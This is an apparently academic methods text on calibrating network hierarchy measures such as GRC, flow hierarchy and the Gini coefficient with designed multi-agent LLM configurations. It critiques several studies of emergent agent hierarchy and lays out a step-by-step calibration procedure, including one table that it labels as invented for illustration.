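When agents choose their own partners, researchers have no preset configuration to check a hierarchy score against. Designed systems could allow this check, because an experimenter knows their links in advance and can change them one at a time. If a measure scores designed systems accurately, researchers have some reason to trust it on emergent structures, which are patterns of links or influence that nobody specified in advance. The strength of that reason depends on how much researchers can infer from a design about hierarchy, and not only about wiring.

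### Known links and known hierarchy

GRC ranks the star as the most hierarchical, followed by the tree and then the chain. Random walk hierarchy ranks the tree first and the star last, and the measures based on cycles give all three the same score. A researcher could use these designs to choose between the measures only if the correct order of the designs were already known, and no configuration specifies that order.

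Mones and colleagues suggest working in the other direction, using a good measure to find the best definition of hierarchy. This may help sharpen a vague concept, but nobody can then test GRC against a definition derived from GRC.

The disagreement has limits, however. The six designs in the test set form 15 pairs. Take seven measures: GRC, random walk hierarchy, flow hierarchy, trophic incoherence, treeness, the arborescence score and the Gini coefficient of outgoing links. On ten of the pairs, no two of these measures contradict each other, although some of them give ties. All five acyclic designs come out at least as hierarchical as the fully connected reciprocal one, the tree at least as hierarchical as the chain, and both the star and the tree at least as hierarchical as the layered and the fully connected acyclic designs. The other five pairs are in dispute:

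| Pair | First design more hierarchical | Second design more hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Star, tree | GRC, Gini | Random walk |
| Star, chain | GRC, Gini, treeness | Random walk |
| Chain, layered | GRC, random walk, arborescence | Gini |
| Chain, fully connected acyclic | Random walk, trophic, arborescence | Gini |
| Layered, fully connected acyclic | Random walk, trophic, arborescence | GRC, Gini |

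Agreement among measures is only weak evidence, because their inventors may share an assumption. For example, none of the seven ranks the fully connected acyclic design above the star, but someone who thinks of hierarchy as a pecking order would.

Another problem with scoring a declared graph is that the score doesn't depend on what the agents do. The seven-agent chain would have a GRC of 0.58 in every run. Such a score can test whether the definition suits the concept, but this can be done by hand. The system has to be run to test whether the software recovers the right links from the log and whether influence follows those links.

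### What designs can fix without a full ranking

Some facts about designs hold even though people disagree about how to rank them all by hierarchy. In the fully connected reciprocal design, swapping any two agents leaves the graph unchanged, so no agent can stand above another. Every link also runs both ways. Any measure of flow hierarchy should therefore give this design its least hierarchical value, and this argument doesn't rely on any existing measure.

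The seven-agent ring is a less secure fixed point. Moving every agent one place along leaves the ring unchanged, so again no agent stands out. But all its links run one way, so anyone who considers rock-paper-scissors fully hierarchical would consider the ring fully hierarchical too. The upper end of the scale is even less secure, because the top score goes to the star on GRC but to every acyclic graph on flow hierarchy.

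It is often easier to agree on how a gradual change to one design affects its hierarchy than on which of two designs is more hierarchical. For example, the workers in the one-way star could start to instruct the hub, one worker at a time, until every link runs in both directions.

| Workers that instruct the hub | GRC | Flow hierarchy | Random walk hierarchy | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
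| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |

All four measures fall at every step, as they should if instructions from below make a group less hierarchical, but they fall at different rates. When three workers instruct the hub, GRC has lost 50 per cent of its initial value, flow hierarchy 67 per cent and the Gini coefficient 22 per cent. The series therefore establishes the order of the seven graphs, but not how much they differ in hierarchy.

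Not every gradual change can test a measure this way. For example, a chain's trophic incoherence is higher after adding one shortcut from the first node to the last than after adding all fifteen possible shortcuts. People disagree about whether shortcuts weaken a hierarchy, so this series cannot show that a measure is wrong.

### Checks for studies of emergent structure

Most studies of emergent structure use their own measures, and each measure could be checked on a suitable designed system. Depth is the clearest case. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, ran about 25,000 tasks with groups of 4 to 256 agents and found that self-organising groups form shallow hierarchies. She measures depth as the longest chain of dependencies between agents. It rises from 1.0 with 4 agents to 2.0 with 64, and no depths are reported for larger groups. In a set of experiments that assigned subtasks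 by competence, depth stayed at 1.0 at every size.

Dochkina does not explain how she identified a dependency or whether depth counts links or agents. She calls a depth of 1.0 trivial, which suggests depth counts agents. A depth of 2 would then require only one agent that depends on one other in a group of 64. She reads it as at most two layers of management, but a manager with 63 subordinates would also have a depth of 2. Larger groups also have more chances to contain a dependency, since 64 agents form 2,016 pairs and four agents form only six. Depth is therefore likely to increase somewhat with group size even if the groups don't become more organised.

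A seven-agent chain would be a useful test of software that measures hierarchy. If each agent after the first needs the previous agent's output to do its part, the longest path has six links. Software that reports a depth of 2 for this system has missed most of the dependencies, so its reports of shallow hierarchies elsewhere would be weak evidence. Dochkina's experiments already include suitable designs. In one protocol, a coordinator assigns roles to all the other agents, which makes a star. In another, agents work in a fixed order and each reads everything its predecessors wrote, which makes a fully connected acyclic graph. With 16 agents, the longest path in that graph has 15 links.

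Her results by task also deserve caution. Average depth is 1.22 for the simplest tasks and 1.56 for the hardest, and she infers that groups build deeper structures for harder work. But the second-simplest tasks have the lowest average, 1.06. Measuring how much the depth of a fixed design varies from run to run would help show whether differences of this size matter.

The direction of a link can be as misleading as a missing link. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, eight agents manage a shared resource for six cycles, and four of them stand for election. An agent's degree centrality is the number of times others mention it or nominate it to speak next. Candidates with a prosocial persona averaged 82.60 and those with a competitive persona 63.40, but the difference was not statistically significant. Betweenness centrality, which reflects how often an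 agent lies on the shortest path between two others, was not concentrated in any type of candidate either. The paper concludes that deliberation remained decentralised.

Suppose a chair nominates each of six speakers in turn and nobody mentions the chair. The chair runs the meeting by any ordinary standard, but its degree centrality is 0 and each speaker's is 1. Betweenness is 0 for everyone, because no speaker can reach the chair and so no path runs through it. Betweenness is also 0 for everyone in a fully connected group of equals. If the speakers answer the chair by name, the chair lies on the shortest path for all 30 ordered pairs of speakers. Both centralities could therefore miss a leader who assigns turns, and betweenness measures relaying more than command.

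This study needs a negative control as well. Its prompts always identify the current leader, so agents may mention the leader because they have just read the name. An experimenter could put a random agent's name in the same place without giving that agent any role, then count how many extra mentions it receives.

#### Differences that arise by chance

Venkatesh and Cui report that the Gini coefficient of contributions rises from 0.20 with 8 agents to 0.39 with 512. This rise may not reflect differences between the agents, because agents that are all alike can still make unequal numbers of contributions. A chain in which every agent contributes exactly once would score 0, even though its wiring puts the agents in a strict order.

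The natural control is a program that assigns each piece of work to a random agent. By chance, some agents would get more work than others. Eight agents averaging six contributions each would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.20, and 512 agents averaging two each would have one of about 0.39. Chance could reproduce both ends of the reported rise if agents in the larger groups contributed much less. Venkatesh and Cui increased the workload along with the group size, which makes this explanation less likely, and their finding that active claims attract further activity is separate evidence of concentration. Still, the coefficient would be easier to interpret next to the value for random assignment with the same number of contributions.

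Chance also matters for authority. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a village of 18 agents for 30 rounds, with five random seeds for each condition. In every round, agents propose how to divide the labour, and each then decides what to do. An agent's authority is how often others adopt its proposals. Authority rises strongly with how much an agent proposes (the regression coefficient is 0.820 when all agents have balanced skills and 0.780 when their skills complement each other). How much agents communicate, how well they have done so far and how strongly they identify with others have no robust effect. Ji and colleagues conclude that authority comes from controlling the agenda.

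An agent that proposes more has more chances to be followed by coincidence. Suppose one proposal in four matches what somebody would have done anyway. Twenty proposals would produce five apparent adoptions, and four proposals would produce one. If authority is measured by total adoptions rather than adoptions per proposal, the regression would show a strong effect even among agents that ignore one another. Running the village with the proposals hidden would show how large this spurious effect is. For a positive control, a program could make everyone adopt whatever one named agent proposes.

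#### Differences that the environment builds in

The same village has two clans of six agents each, and six agents without family. With balanced skills, 34.2 per cent of proposals stay within a clan and 6.9 per cent go from one clan to the other. Proposals spread evenly over all pairs of agents would give 20 and 24 per cent, so the agents favour their own clan. Part of this pattern may come from the software, which first sorts agents into communities by how close they feel to one another and then has them make proposals inside those communities. Assigning communities at random in some runs would separate the effect of the sorting from the agents' own preference.

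*Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* raises a similar question about prominence. Its networks start with four unconnected agents, two of each type, and develop over 100 steps. At each step, an administrator program picks candidate partners, one agent sends the other a message, and the receiver decides how many tokens, how many extra rounds and how much reasoning effort to give the connection. The administrator favours the type that has already communicated more, but picks agents at random within each type. The paper finds that prominent types become more prominent.

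It's possible to work out what the administrator would do to agents with no preferences. Let θ be one type's share of incoming communication, r its share of new agents, and q the proportion of steps in which existing agents write to a new one. If every connection gets the same weight, the type's expected share of what a step adds is

q × r + (1 − q) × π

where π, its chance of being picked, lies between θ and r in the long run. This equals θ only when θ = r. The type's share of communication therefore tends towards its share of the agents, and the administrator cannot create a lasting gap by itself.

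Picking types in proportion to prominence can enlarge an imbalance between them, however. Suppose that half the new agents belong to type R, that a new agent is the sender in a third of the steps, and that receivers give R twice the weight they give the other type. With many candidates at each step, R's share of outgoing communication settles at about 0.61 if the administrator ignores prominence, and at about 0.73 if it picks types in proportion to prominence. An experimenter could run the same procedure with a program in place of the agents, set the weights to known values, and check whether the analysis recovers them.

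The paper's measure of influence, a type's outgoing communication divided by its incoming communication, also needs a check. In a star whose hub has two-way links of equal weight to six workers, the hub sends six units and receives six, so its influence is 1. The workers together also send six and receive six, so their influence is the same as the hub's, even though the hub takes part in every exchange.

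### What small designs leave out

The six designs are small, free of noise and fixed. Their links all have the same strength, and each design follows a single pattern. Emergent groups differ in all these respects, so a score can mean something different for them.

Change over time is the most serious difference for groups that elect or rotate their leaders. Suppose seven agents take turns as hub for one round each, and the hub instructs the other six. Each round is a one-way star with a GRC of 1. Merging the seven rounds gives the fully connected reciprocal design, with a GRC of 0. The merged score correctly indicates that there is no permanent leader, but not that every round had one.

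Systems that mix forms cause a different problem, because a single score may not describe any of their parts. If a manager agent instructs three workers while three other agents discuss as equals, GRC and flow hierarchy both give 0.33 for the whole system, although the manager's team would score 1 on its own and the discussion group would score 0.

Mones and colleagues' network model with an adjustable level of hierarchy is an intermediate test case between small designed systems and emergent groups. Its networks are larger and noisier than the small designs, but the researcher still controls one property, p. The model starts with a tree and adds links to it. A share p of the added links must run from a higher level to a lower one, and the rest join any two nodes at random. Some of the random links also point down, so p is not the total share of added links that do. With 2,000 nodes and an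 average of three outgoing links per node, the tree supplies about a third of all links. GRC and its spread between networks both rise with p. At a given p, GRC is lower in denser networks.

Even in this model, the researcher knows only that a higher p means fewer links that run sideways or upwards, not how much hierarchy the network contains. At p = 1 the network has no cycles, so flow hierarchy is 1. But the 1,999 nodes below the root have about 6,000 incoming links between them, so the arborescence score is only 0.33. A measure therefore passes the test if it moves in the right direction as p changes, whatever value it reaches.

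The model can also be scaled down to a group of agents. The seven-agent binary tree has a GRC of 0.89 and leaves room for 36 further links:

| Link added to the tree | Possible links | Average GRC |
|---|---|---|
| Downwards | 8 | 0.88 |
| Sideways | 14 | 0.84 |
| Upwards | 14 | 0.73 |
| Any, at random | 36 | 0.80 |

As in the large networks, upward links lower the score most. But raising p from 0 to 1 increases the average score only from 0.80 to 0.88, and the scores for a random link have a standard deviation of 0.08. One network of this size is therefore almost useless for estimating p. Averaging 25 of them reduces the standard error to under 0.02, which is enough to detect the difference. An experimenter could configure a real agent system from each of these graphs to test the measure on irregular but known structures.

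### A calibration step by step

Suppose a researcher has watched seven agents choose whom to instruct, found 12 links among them, and wants to know what the network's GRC means. The calibration could go as follows.

1. **State the concept.** The researcher wants to know how much further one agent's instructions reach than everyone else's. GRC fits this question. Random walk hierarchy would suit someone who wanted to know how closely the group resembles a pyramid.

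2. **Fix the rules for links.** A → B means that A told B to do something. Reports and acknowledgements do not count. The same rules have to apply to the designs and to the emergent group.

3. **Match size and density.** Every link lets its sender reach its receiver, so the agents' reaches add up to at least the number of links, L. Nobody can reach more than N − 1 others. In a group with at least N − 1 links, GRC therefore cannot exceed

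   (N(N − 1) − L) / (N − 1)²

For seven agents, the highest possible score is 1 with six links, 0.83 with 12, 0.58 with 21 and 0 with 42. The fully connected acyclic design has 21 links, so its score of 0.58 is the maximum for that number, although it looks middling. A group with 12 links cannot score above 0.83, so it would be unfair to compare it with the one-way star, which has only six links.

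4. **Choose controls.** For the positive control, a head instructs three deputies and three juniors, and each deputy also instructs two of the juniors, so that every junior has two deputies. This takes 12 links and reaches the limit of 0.83. For the negative control, each junior instructs the head instead of the reverse. All seven agents can then reach one another, so GRC is 0.

5. **Vary one thing gradually.** Turning round the links between the head and the juniors one at a time leads from the positive control to the negative one. The number of links stays at 12 throughout. GRC goes from 0.83 to 0.44, 0.17 and 0.

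6. **Run the designs.** Each of the four graphs gets 30 runs in one program, with the same model, task and roles. The researcher writes down the expected order beforehand, so that a surprising result counts against the method.

7. **Compare the three graphs.** If the agents acknowledge every instruction and the software mistakes this for an instruction, all links in the message graph become reciprocal and all four designs score 0. The declared graph exposes the mistake, and the researcher can correct the software before using it on the emergent group. The intervention test then gives the influence graph.

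The results for influence might look like this. The last two columns are invented for illustration.

| Juniors that instruct the head | GRC of the declared graph | Average GRC of influence | Range of two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.54–0.86 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.21–0.61 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.02–0.38 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0–0.15 |

If the emergent group's influence has a GRC of 0.35, it lies outside the ranges of both controls. That value is compatible with either one or two juniors instructing the head, so the researcher cannot use the calibration to distinguish these cases. The ranges have to describe single runs because the researcher has only one run of the emergent group. The averages have standard errors of only about 0.02, so using them instead would make the comparison look far more exact than it is.

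8. **Hold out a framework.** The researcher settles all thresholds and link rules with two software frameworks, then repeats the designs in a third. Suppose the design with one reversed link averages 0.50 there, with a range of 0.30 to 0.70. An emergent score of 0.65 would have excluded this design according to the earlier range, but no longer does. The published range should therefore cover all three frameworks.

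9. **Hold out a design.** Suppose five agents form a strict order in which each instructs everyone below it, while the other two instruct only each other. This group has seven agents, 12 links and a declared GRC of 0.44, exactly like the design with one reversed link. Flow hierarchy separates them, with 0.83 for the mixed group and 0.58 for the other.

10. **Report the score with its range and its rivals.** In this example, the researcher could report a GRC of 0.35, say that it falls between the two controls, and name the designs that could have produced it. If the mixed group from step 9 turns out to have a similar range on the influence graph, it belongs on that list as well.
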